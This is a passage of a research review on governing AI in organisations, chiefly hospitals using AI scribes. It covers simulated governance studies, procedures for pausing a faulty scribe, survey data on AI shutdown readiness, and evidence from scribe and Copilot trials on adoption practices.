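Some researchers think the problem itself is wrongly framed. Ruster and Davis question the whole metaphor of a gap that needs a bridge. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people do not begin with finished principles and then implement them. They work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and problems. On this account a concern can disappear at any of four points:

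- **Perception:** nobody recognises it. One interviewee, asked about the risk of profiling people by nationality or race, had almost nothing to say.
- **Judgement:** people recognise it but decide that something else matters more.
- **Action:** they think it important but lack the time, money or authority to act, or they regard it as someone else's job.
- **The finished system:** they act on it, but the system includes only part of what they wanted, or the change does not last. One interviewee described tools that nobody continued after the staff left.

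Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, object instead that organisations treat value and responsibility as a trade-off they can settle once, although new technology and rules keep reopening it. The point is sensible, but their formal proof that trade-off thinking makes the tension between the two grow assumes that organisations always respond late to change. The proof is therefore little evidence of how real organisations behave.

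The critics are right that "the gap" is too crude a diagnosis, and the four points are more useful to a hospital because each has its own remedy. But the critics' evidence doesn't refute the other explanations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's own list of causes includes lack of authority and competing priorities, and they relied on what 14 people told them without observing anyone at work. "A gap between principle and practice" is also still accurate for specific promises, such as when the hospital's policy says that a doctor checks every note but the doctors sign without reading.

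### Seeing a risk and being able to act on it

The simulated lender in Simons and Broniatowski tested the problem of authority directly. Its four roles were a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. In each role, the language model faced three difficult situations with the loan-scoring model and the same three with the underwriters' assistant:

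- a borderline refusal of credit with a weak justification;
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group;
- staff who had drifted from the intended way of working and relied too much on the system.

The model produced five answers for each of the 24 combinations. An answer had "governance value" if the work it described would help the lender see, decide on or correct a problem. To count as plausible risk reduction, the answer also had to include an explanation of how that work would make harm less likely or less serious.

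All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role and translating the framework into work for that role. But governance value appeared in all 30 of the top executive's answers, 18 of the line executive's 30, 6 of the middle manager's and 3 of the system owner's. The system owner's answers often proposed sensible monitoring and documentation that never reached anyone who could act on it.

The type of system made a different kind of difference:

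| | Scoring model | Underwriters' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Among answers with governance value, 63% of those about the scoring model also offered plausible risk reduction, compared with 17% of those about the assistant. Answers about the lending disparity had governance value most often (28 of 40), probably because lenders already have legal and compliance staff who deal with discrimination. Over-reliance on the assistant was the hardest case. Seven of the 20 answers about it had governance value, but none offered plausible risk reduction. This should worry a hospital with an AI scribe, since doctors may come to rely too much on its drafts.

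Language models both gave the answers and scored them, so these numbers do not measure real organisations. The scoring also favoured executives, because answers needed a clear route to someone with the power to change things, and executives already have that power. Simons and Broniatowski warn against concluding that executives reason better. They also note that the simulated staff knew unusually well who could make each decision, so real employees might do worse.

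The simulation suggests hypotheses that a hospital could check. One is that giving the scribe's owner a direct line to an executive would help more than another monitoring report. The hospital could ask the owner what would happen after a report of a dangerous fault, then send a test report and see whether the prediction was right.

### Organisations that closed part of the gap

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an AI start-up that makes training and support products for industry. The company was certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but certification had not made its developers aware of what the EU AI Act might require of each product. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, turned parts of the Act into 14 requirements and held a workshop with eight of the technical staff. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most the company's leaders would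 pay for.

Small groups wrote down what they already did about each requirement, what they needed and what they could do next. The whole team then plotted the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. After the workshop, the company put the chosen actions into the software it used to assign ordinary development work.

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. They had been relying on customers' incomplete descriptions of faults, and a new logging tool would let them trace those faults and address the Act's logging rule. An audit found that the product already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI. But the developers said technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and they rated it, formal risk management and data governance as a lot of work for little effect.

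This is encouraging evidence that a short meeting can turn legal text into work that people will do. But the study covered one small company and had no comparison group, and the researchers, one of whom was the company's governance officer, followed the results for only eight weeks. Seven of the eight participants still said afterwards that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. The high-risk rules didn't apply to the company's current products, so it faced less pressure than a hospital with a triage tool might.

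Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews include two more examples. One team was developing a screening tool for workers at risk of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted the tool to store photographs so they could tell apart people with similar names, but the team judged this too dangerous for the workers and left photographs out. The chatbot's developers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they added a quick-exit button, avoided user accounts and made sessions reset after two hours of inactivity.

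In both cases a concern about safety changed the product, though the interviews cannot show whether the change made anyone safer. A member of the first team credited the change to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Another interviewee could refuse to share victims' data with law enforcement because the unit's official job was protection. A hospital could give its clinical safety officer similar time and authority by setting aside paid hours for the work and writing the power to stop a product into the job description.

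### Who sits on the committee and who can stop a system

Many health care frameworks call for a committee, but the low implementability scores reported by Alami and colleagues suggest that they say little about how to run one. Research on companies offers little more guidance. Deng and colleagues found that review boards for algorithms are still rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to everyday development. They also warn of symbolic compliance, where an organisation creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does.

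A mid-sized hospital probably doesn't need a new committee. Its patient safety committee could discuss AI once a month, with these people present:

- the medical director, who chairs the discussion and can commit money;
- the clinical safety officer, the data protection officer and someone from IT security;
- a doctor and a nurse who use the tools;
- someone from purchasing, who knows what the contracts allow;
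- a patient representative.

The person who wants to buy a product should present the case for it but have no vote.

A monthly committee is far too slow to handle a dangerous fault. Suppose the scribe's two pilot clinics see 200 patients a day. A complaint would wait about ten working days for the next meeting on average, during which the scribe would produce 2,000 more notes. If 0.5% of the signed notes contained a serious error, that would mean ten more patients with one in their records. The power to stop a system should therefore belong to individuals who are on duty. For the scribe, the hospital might write:

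| Decision | Who can make it | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using it in one consultation | The doctor, who must also stop if the patient objects | Immediately |
| Pause it in one clinic | The senior doctor on duty or the clinical safety officer | 15 minutes |
| Pause it across the hospital | The clinical safety officer, or the duty manager at night | One hour |
| Restart it | The medical director, after seeing test results | No deadline |
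| Approve a new use or withdraw the product | The medical director, with the committee's advice | Next meeting |

Stopping the scribe should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause usually means only an afternoon of typing. The clinical safety officer must be able to pause it without the medical director's consent, since the director may have approved the purchase and be reluctant to admit a mistake.

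A doctor who dislikes the scribe could keep pausing it for trivial reasons. The clinical safety officer can deal with this by reviewing every pause within one working day and asking the medical director to lift any that has no good reason. The committee can look for patterns later. It should not punish anyone for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or staff will hesitate when the danger is real.

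The rules for pausing an AI system should depend on what the system does. Switching off a sepsis alert could leave patients without a warning they need, so the person who pauses it must also start a substitute, such as extra checks by nurses. A bank that pauses its credit model can send applications to human underwriters, but it needs enough of them to prevent a long queue. If a benefits agency stops a faulty fraud model, it should also suspend any penalties based on the model's output. Otherwise people will keep losing money because of a system the agency no longer trusts.

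### How fast organisations can stop AI

Many organisations do not know whether they could meet targets like these. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 of them worldwide how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

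Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested that process regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). By comparison, 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, so about three times as many reported a full policy as reported a regularly tested way to stop AI. One in five respondents didn't know who would be responsible if AI caused harm.

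The ISACA poll measured people's beliefs rather than actual shutdown times. Someone who answered "don't know" may work with a colleague who knows what to do. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits from the impression that organisations are unprepared. The published figures do not separate hospitals from other employers. Even so, if most security and audit staff do not know the answer, a nurse on a night shift probably doesn't either.

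The hospital can find out by extending its test of disabling the scribe's account. It should start timing when someone notices a fault, because timing only the technical shutdown would miss delays like the one in the Medicare breach, where the warning email went unread for more than a day.

### One complaint about the scribe

Suppose a doctor at one of the pilot clinics, which treats arthritis, notices that the scribe's draft tells a patient to take methotrexate every day, although the doctor had said once a week. Taking the weekly dose every day can kill. The doctor corrects the draft in a few seconds.

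Doctors may not report an error they have corrected in a draft, because correcting drafts is part of the job. The hospital therefore tells them to report any wrong drug, dose or allergy, even if they caught it before signing. A button beside the draft sends the report to the clinical safety officer's phone, or to the duty manager's at night. It also records the scribe's version number and stops the supplier from deleting the recording after the usual seven days.

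The doctor has to add only a sentence or two. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that a warning should answer "so what, and now what?" for the person who receives it. A report that says "scribe inaccurate again" answers neither question. A better one says, "The scribe changed weekly methotrexate to daily, which could kill someone if another doctor copies it. Please check other notes and consider a pause."

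The clinical safety officer reads this at 11.10. The hospital needs a separate rule for complaints because its suspension thresholds mostly count errors in a random monthly sample. Without that rule, the officer might decide that a single error, caught by a doctor, doesn't outweigh the time the scribe saves. Under the rule, if an error could have killed or seriously injured someone, the officer pauses the scribe in that clinic and searches for similar errors. An officer who decides against a pause must write down why.

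By 11.25 IT has blocked the clinic's access to the scribe and confirmed that it no longer works there, so the doctors go back to typing. IT can act this quickly only because it already has the list of people who can order a pause and does not ask for an executive's signature.

The officer's team then checks the 40 signed notes from the past month that mention methotrexate, and finds that two say "daily". Staff ring both patients, who have been taking the drug once a week, and correct the notes. They also warn the patients' family doctors, who had received copies. Nobody yet knows whether other weekly drugs are affected, so at 14.10 the officer extends the pause to the second clinic and tells the medical director and the supplier.

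On Thursday the supplier offers an update that corrects the error for methotrexate. This may be too narrow, because the hospital wanted safe doses and the supplier has fixed one drug. University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* argues that some narrowing is inevitable when people turn a principle into action, and suggests asking how easily complaints from outsiders can reverse it. The hospital records several acted consultations about other weekly medicines, plays each to the new version three times, and finds that one draft still lists a bone drug as "daily".

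The medical director therefore refuses to restart the scribe until the supplier changes it to leave every dose's frequency blank for the doctor to fill in. The supplier makes the change by the following Wednesday, the new version passes the same test, and both clinics start using the scribe again. The hospital adds the new recordings to the set it plays after every update, in case the fault returns in a later version.

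The clinical safety officer also has to tell the doctor about the pause on the same day, and about the outcome when the scribe is back in use, because a doctor who hears nothing may well correct the next wrong dose without reporting it. All the pilot doctors get a short message explaining why the frequency is now blank. Otherwise, some would assume it was a fault and others might leave it empty.

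Patients also need a way to report errors, because someone who reads "daily" in their own record cannot press the doctor's button. The complaints office should forward any report of a wrong drug, dose or allergy to the clinical safety officer within the hour. At its next meeting, the committee reviews how long each step took and whether the pause should have covered both clinics from the start. A month later it checks a sample of signed notes to see whether doctors are filling in the blank correctly.

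## Which practices help adoption

A hospital that can quickly stop using a bad AI scribe may still get little benefit from a good one. Studies of AI adoption often fail to distinguish between buying a tool, using it and benefiting from it safely. A hospital buys a scribe when it signs the contract, and its doctors use the scribe when they switch it on in real consultations. The hospital benefits safely only if the scribe saves time or effort without putting dangerous errors into the record. A practice can help with one of these outcomes without helping with the others.

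Staff may make little use of a tool their organisation has bought. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, counted clinicians as adopters from the day they received access to an AI scribe. Of the 1,357 adopters whose use they could measure, 57% used it for fewer than half of their notes. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot among nurse practitioners and similar staff in which individual use ranged from 30% to 89% of visits. Neither the employer nor the supplier recorded why clinicians left the scribe off, so nobody could tell whether patients had refused, the product had failed or the clinicians preferred typing.

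### Which American hospitals have AI

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 national survey. It found that 81% used AI of some kind, 77% used generative AI and 73% used AI to draft notes from consultations. Hospitals with AI used it, on average, in about nine of the 16 ways listed in the survey.

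The share of hospitals with predictive AI is almost certainly 69%. The paper gives 66% in one place and 69% in others, but according to its appendix, 66% of hospitals used both predictive and generative AI and another 3% used only predictive AI.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI integrated with the patient record system nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025. The 2025 figure was slightly above the 56% that hospitals' own plans had implied a year earlier. Richwine and colleagues instead compare the 32% with their 77%, which makes growth look larger than it was because the 77% is not limited to generative AI integrated with the record system.

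All these figures show only whether a hospital has AI. A hospital with an AI scribe in one clinic counts the same as one with a scribe in every clinic, and the survey had no question about whether either had benefited.

Belonging to a multi-hospital system and using patient record software from Epic, the market leader, predicted adoption most strongly. Hospitals in a system were 16 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use generative AI and 24 points more likely to use predictive AI. Hospitals with Epic software were 20 points more likely to use generative AI and 21 points more likely to use predictive AI. These estimates adjust for size, location, ownership and profit margins.

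These findings are still associations. A hospital may have chosen Epic years ago and be buying AI now because it cares about technology, in which case switching to Epic would not make a reluctant hospital more eager to adopt AI. In the 2024 survey, 68% of system hospitals used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 31% of independent ones. After Everson and colleagues adjusted for record supplier, experience with predictive AI and other characteristics, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. System membership may still matter if systems help their hospitals by giving them better software and earlier experience with AI, because the adjustment would hide that help.

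Hospitals that used AI from their record supplier also reported 2.48 more uses than other hospitals with AI. This could plausibly be because a feature inside familiar software is easier to adopt than a separate product. But part of the difference may arise because a hospital with ten AI uses is more likely to have got at least one from its record supplier than a hospital with two. Hospitals that used AI from other companies also reported more uses (1.24 more), as did hospitals that developed their own (1.72 more).

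### What trials of scribes found

Doctors who ask for a scribe may differ from colleagues who don't. For example, they may be further behind with their notes. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the tool at random.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and a third carried on as before. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a study of 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin. Each practitioner received an AI scribe in one of three randomly assigned waves, six weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the control group.

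Rotenstein and colleagues ran a much larger, non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. They compared how working time changed over the same period for clinicians with and without a scribe. This comparison accounts for any constant difference between the groups, but not for a difference that was already growing.

| Study | Use of the scribe | Time spent on notes |
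|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% less than the control group |
| The same trial, DAX Copilot | 33.5% of visits | 1.7% less, which could be chance |
| Afshar and Baumann | 71% of notes (median) | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Varied widely | 16 minutes less per eight hours of booked patient time |

The savings are real but modest. The Nabla figure is an average over all notes, including notes from the 70% of visits in which physicians left the scribe off. If the whole saving came from the visits that used it, each of those notes took roughly a third less time. Using a scribe in every visit might not triple the benefit, because physicians probably switched it on where they expected it to help. The trial ended in January 2025, and both products have probably changed since.

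Weaker study designs tend to give more favourable results. Time per note fell by 28.3% in McLeod Health's pilot, which had no control group. In the nurse practitioners' pilot, clinicians with the scribe averaged 6 minutes a note, 57% less than the 14 minutes averaged by colleagues outside the pilot. Some of that gap may have existed before the scribe was introduced. A hospital that budgets on such figures could save much less than it expects.

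Scribes may also reduce doctors' after-hours work less than buyers hope. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that this work fell by 30 minutes in the UW Health trial. The trial team's slides show that excluding the most extreme 3% of observations reduces the estimate to about 11 minutes, which is not statistically significant. Rotenstein and colleagues found no clear change in after-hours work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty. Its pooled estimate is compatible with a large saving or a moderate loss, and products from two companies dominate the studies.

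The evidence on how doctors feel is somewhat more consistent. Measures of burnout and workload improved with both products in the three-group trial, including the one that saved no clear amount of time. Burnout fell by about 20% at UW Health. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the trials. Everyone in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, though, so hope and novelty could have influenced their answers. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the five-centre study, said in a statement from Mass General Brigham that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the change in burnout. Doctors interviewed at UW Health said they paid more attention to patients and felt less mental strain.

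### Whether the benefit is safe

The trials provide much weaker evidence on errors than on time. Physicians in the three-group trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. These results are reassuring about common, obvious harm, but they provide little evidence about errors that physicians failed to notice, such as a false allergy, because physicians could not have reported them.

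Afshar and Baumann report an average accuracy score of 4.44 for nearly 8,000 notes. The score is apparently out of 5 and was apparently assigned by a language model. A set of notes with an average that high can still include some dangerous ones. Fox and colleagues looked for individual errors and found verified failures in almost a third of notes.

Comparisons with human writers are less favourable. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standard consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know whether a human or an AI had written each note, scored the human notes higher in every case. However, the clinicians wrote from recordings and may have taken more care than they could in a busy clinic. The rating scale's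 reliability is also doubtful, because Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes on the original version of the scale barely agreed.

An AI scribe can save money without saving much time if it replaces something expensive. UW Health cut the number of practitioners who used remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and its spending on those scribes fell by $4.4 million. A hospital whose doctors type their own notes can't save money this way. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician, mostly from about one extra visit every two weeks. The hospital would have to weigh that income against the price of the licence and the time spent on testing.

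### Office assistants in government

Office assistants draft emails, summarise documents and search an organisation's files. Two British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 reached very different conclusions.

The Government Digital Service ran the larger trial, with 20,000 civil servants over three months. It reported in 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The users estimated this themselves, and there was no control group.

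The Department for Business and Trade distributed 1,000 Copilot licences in the same period. Most users were satisfied and thought Copilot saved time on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that it had made them more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

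Both evaluations could be right. A civil servant might save 26 minutes on emails and spend them correcting a spreadsheet. Time saved a few minutes at a time may also never lead to extra work that an evaluator can count. The larger trial is reasonable evidence that staff like the tool, but weak evidence that an agency could do the same work with fewer people. The smaller one suggests that an agency should approve the tool task by task, allowing it for summaries before data analysis.

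Regular use was also a problem. In the Australian government's 2024 Copilot trial, only about a third of participants used the tool every day.

### What banks report

*Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries. 99% said their bank used AI in making decisions, while 18% said it had AI governance in operation. Only 19% said their bank monitored drift in real time, and 42% said it had no switch to shut down a misbehaving model.

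These numbers call for caution because SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, commissioned the survey. The banks outside the 18% must have some oversight, since American regulators have supervised banks' models for many years. The executives may have been thinking of a complete programme for generative AI when they answered.

The survey also cannot show whether governance helps banks to adopt AI. If 99% have adopted it, only about three of the 300 have not, which is too few to compare with the rest. Banks can start using AI before their governance is ready, but the survey does not show how many regretted doing so.

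Individual banks' announcements have a similar weakness. UBS says it has given employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents, but it would be more useful to know how many employees still used theirs a month later, and for what. Noto reports that JPMorgan Chase has been more selective, using its own models for fraud prevention and other work while restricting outside agents' access to its systems. The restriction is a sensible security precaution, but there is no comparison bank to show how it affects adoption.

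### Software, shared services and staged pilots

There is fairly good evidence that integration with existing software helps adoption. It fits the survey results for Epic hospitals, and a doctor who has to open a second program and copy text across has a reason to stop using it. But hospitals don't have to buy everything from their record supplier. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used products from other companies and 61% used their record supplier's. The supplier's own product was most popular for work done inside the record. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients through the record system's portal, 77% relied on the supplier's tool alone. For chatbots on a website, 83% relied only on other sources.

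There is much less evidence that integration makes the benefit larger or safer. All five centres in Rotenstein and colleagues' study used Epic, so the study could not compare integrated products with poorly integrated ones.

The evidence that shared services help adoption is indirect. Hospitals in larger systems adopt and test AI more often, but a system gives its members money, bargaining power and common software as well as shared experts, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of these. An independent hospital that joined a regional testing service would get only the shared experts. Very small, remote hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but, encouragingly, the gap for generative AI was too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because AI scribes, which use generative AI, need less local data and fewer specialists to start.

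The trials support staged pilots more than any other practice, mainly because a pilot shows whether a tool works before the hospital pays for everyone to have it. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that UW Health staggered start dates partly because it could not install the scribe for all its practitioners at once. This also gave it a control group at little extra cost. By January 2026, UW Health had expanded the scribe from 66 practitioners to 556, who used it for 64% of suitable notes.

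The hospital could do the same with the 24 doctors in its pilot clinics, drawing lots for the order:

| Weeks | Doctors 1–8 | Doctors 9–16 | Doctors 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Scribe | Typing | Typing |
| 5–8 | Scribe | Scribe | Typing |
| 9–12 | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |

If the record system is slow one week and adds two minutes to every note, doctors with and without the scribe are both affected, so the comparison stays fair. In a simple before-and-after pilot, the delay would appear to be caused by the scribe. To measure use and safe benefit, the hospital should record how many suitable consultations used the scribe, the time per note and the serious errors left in signed notes. It should also ask doctors why they left the scribe off.

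A pilot with 24 doctors is too small to detect a modest saving. UW Health designed its trial to detect a moderate effect on wellbeing and enrolled almost three times as many people. The UW Health participants were also volunteers who owned an Apple device and had completed training, so doctors who join later may well use the scribe less. The hospital could include a few sceptics in the pilot to get an early idea of whether they do.

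### Problems, approvals, training and owners

Starting from a defined problem is sensible advice, but no trial compared projects that began with a problem against projects that began with a product. The results of the three-group trial do show why the choice matters. A hospital that bought DAX Copilot to shorten notes would have judged it a failure, while one that bought it to reduce exhaustion might have called it a success. A hospital that has not chosen its goal in advance can pick whichever result looks better. UW Health already measured its staff's burnout routinely, so it had a problem, a baseline and a suitable questionnaire before it introduced the scribe.

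Organisations could pre-approve low-risk uses by publishing a list of tasks that staff may start at once, such as summarising a routine meeting with an approved tool. In a survey of 1,200 business leaders by the software company OneTrust, 33% had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not come quickly enough, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. A faster route could therefore plausibly draw people back to approved tools, but the survey did not test this. A badly written list could also allow a harmful use that looks harmless.

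Doctors need training before they can use a scribe competently. UW Health required it of everyone who joined the trial, so the trial cannot show how much the training contributed. The experiments on AI training do not settle the question either.

Of these practices, naming owners has the least direct evidence. That evidence comes from interviews and a simulation, since only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. The practice still deserves support because it costs very little.

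### Whether governance slows adoption

In central review, one group examines AI proposals from the whole organisation. Critics say this delays useful tools, while defenders say it gives people the confidence to use them. Business surveys contain evidence for both views.

OneTrust and its research partner found that 96% of the leaders they surveyed had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI project in the past year. A company with 50 projects would count even if only one of them needed an extra form. The figure also doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. For example, a review that holds up an AI scribe for a month slows adoption, but the delay is worthwhile if the review finds that the scribe invents physical examinations.

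IBM surveyed 2,000 technology executives and found that 77% thought AI adoption was outpacing governance, which suggests that governance was not slowing adoption much. IBM and OneTrust both sell software for governing AI, so IBM benefits if executives think their governance is too weak, and OneTrust benefits if they think it is too slow. The surveys may still be accurate, but they are not neutral advice for buyers.

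EconoTimes also reports an EY survey of 202 executives, in which 98% said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy and 47% said it had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment. Slow reviews may therefore have less influence when the stakes are high. In a KPMG survey, by contrast, organisations that built governance into their decisions reported stronger performance. The KPMG survey did not establish that governance caused the better results, and both firms sell advice on AI governance.

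The 2024 hospital survey provides the most informative evidence, because it measured specific practices and was not tied to selling a product. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three checks each hospital ran on most or all of its predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after deployment. They then looked at whether each hospital had generative AI in its record system.

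| Checks on predictive AI | Used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did any checking were much more likely to use generative AI than those that did none. After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals with one check were still 23 percentage points more likely than those with none to use it or plan to within a year. This is evidence against the idea that governance stops adoption.

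Yet hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to have started using generative AI than those that did one or two, and twice as many of them were still planning to. They may have waited so that they could test the technology first. If so, thorough governance delays adoption by perhaps a year but doesn't prevent it. By the following year, 61% of all hospitals had generative AI in their record systems, so many of those plans probably went ahead.

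Adoption may lead to governance rather than the other way round, because a hospital that buys a lot of AI soon needs people to check it. Wealth could also produce both, since a rich hospital can afford the tools and the analysts. The apparent delay might have another explanation, such as a large hospital chain that tests everything centrally and installs new software everywhere on the same date. The survey covered each hospital only once, so finding out whether governance or adoption came first would require repeated observations of the same hospitals.

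A group of hospitals could run a fairer test by randomly sending low-risk requests either to the usual committee or to a short pre-approved route. They would then compare the number of days until staff used the tool, the share still using it after three months, and the problems each route missed. High-risk requests would go to full review throughout.

Until someone runs such a test, the hospital can measure its own delays. If a request takes eight weeks but involves only five hours of work, almost all the delay is waiting. The hospital could shorten the wait by letting the clinical safety officer decide low-risk cases between meetings, without checking anything less carefully. If most of the eight weeks is instead spent testing the product on real notes, the hospital would learn less about the product by shortening the process.

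### The practices graded

The grades below assess use and safe benefit separately. "Moderate" means that a controlled comparison, or a large and consistent association with a believable explanation, supports the practice. "Low" means that the support comes from weaker associations, interviews, opinion or common sense. No practice is graded "high", which would require several controlled comparisons of the practice itself with similar results. A low grade reflects thin evidence and doesn't show that a practice fails, so a hospital may still reasonably adopt an inexpensive one.

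| Practice | Best evidence | Confidence that it increases use | Confidence that it leads to safe benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined problem | Trials in which the verdict on a scribe depended on the outcome chosen | Low | Low |
| Staged pilot | UW Health's randomised start dates, followed by a wide rollout | Low | Moderate, because it can expose a tool that does not work |
| Pre-approved low-risk uses | Executives' reports of staff turning to unapproved tools | Low | Low |
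| Integration in existing software | Richwine and colleagues' survey of 2,203 hospitals | Moderate | Low |
| Shared services | Higher adoption and more testing in multi-hospital systems | Low, because systems differ in many other ways | Low |
| Central review | Everson and colleagues' survey, with results in both directions | Low | Low |
| Training | Trials that required it but did not test it, and experiments with mixed results | Low | Low |
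| Named owners | Interviews and a simulation | Low | Low |
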